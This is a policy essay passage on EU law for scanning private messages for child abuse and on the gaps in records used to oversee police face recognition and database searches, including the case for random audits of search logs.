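The ePrivacy Directive normally forbids companies from scanning private messages, but in 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption for those that chose to scan for child abuse. They could keep data about suspected abuse for at most 12 months. Software that scanned text could detect only patterns pointing to possible abuse, and had to be unable to work out the substance of a conversation. Keyword tools easily meet that condition, but a modern language model detects grooming by following what two people are talking about, so the condition would still restrict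 its use if regulators enforced it.

Lawmakers extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026. It lapsed then after Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree on another extension. Without an exemption, a company that scans private messages needs another law to authorise it. The two institutions also disagree about a permanent law, largely over targeting. Parliament's 2023 position would allow scanning only of people or groups whom a judge has reasonable grounds to link to child abuse. The Council's November 2025 position drops the Commission's proposal for compulsory scanning but would let companies keep scanning everyone voluntarily.

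The best evidence for scanning comes from an earlier gap in the law. In December 2020, when the directive began to cover messaging apps, Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. Over the next 18 weeks, reports of abuse from the EU to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, fell by 58%. Child protection groups argue that each missing report may be a child whom nobody found. The drop shows that the companies' scanning produces most of the reports, and that a legal limit can quickly change what a large company does. It does not show how many children the reports protect. Germany's federal police found that about 48% of the 206,000 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024 were not criminally relevant under German law. Some of those reports concerned material that is legal in Germany, so the figure is not a software error rate, but the police still received each user's data.

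The Commission had to assess whether the temporary exemption was proportionate, but said in 2023 that the data did not allow a definite conclusion, partly because companies and governments counted different things. End-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages, limits scanning more firmly than any of these rules. Meta began turning it on by default in Messenger in December 2023.

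### What the records leave out

All these figures come from people who had a reason to publish them, a legal duty to do so or a court case to answer. The Met counts arrests and false alerts, which suit its case and are easy to count. When asked why it had not scanned a large march, it said its policy does not require it to record decisions not to deploy. Without such records, nobody can tell whether its proportionality assessments ever lead officers to decide against deployment.

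Outside inspectors see more, but the public may not learn all of what they find. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited face recognition at two Welsh forces and published a summary. Computer Weekly reported that the summary listed retention policies among the areas for improvement but left open key questions about the deployments, and that the ICO did not answer its questions about the recommendations. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that in a later round the ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. That suggests widespread gaps in procedure, but it does not show whether officers misused anything.

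Logs have a different weakness because they contain only what the system recorded and what the officer typed. If a detective in Sedgwick had looked up his former girlfriend twice and entered a real case number, probably no one would have noticed. An agency can also email a saved search result to another agency without adding an entry to the log.

Random checks would help. Inspectors could draw 300 searches from a log and ask for the case file behind each one. Even if all 300 were proper, up to about 1% of all searches could still be improper, or about 120,000 in a log of 12 million.
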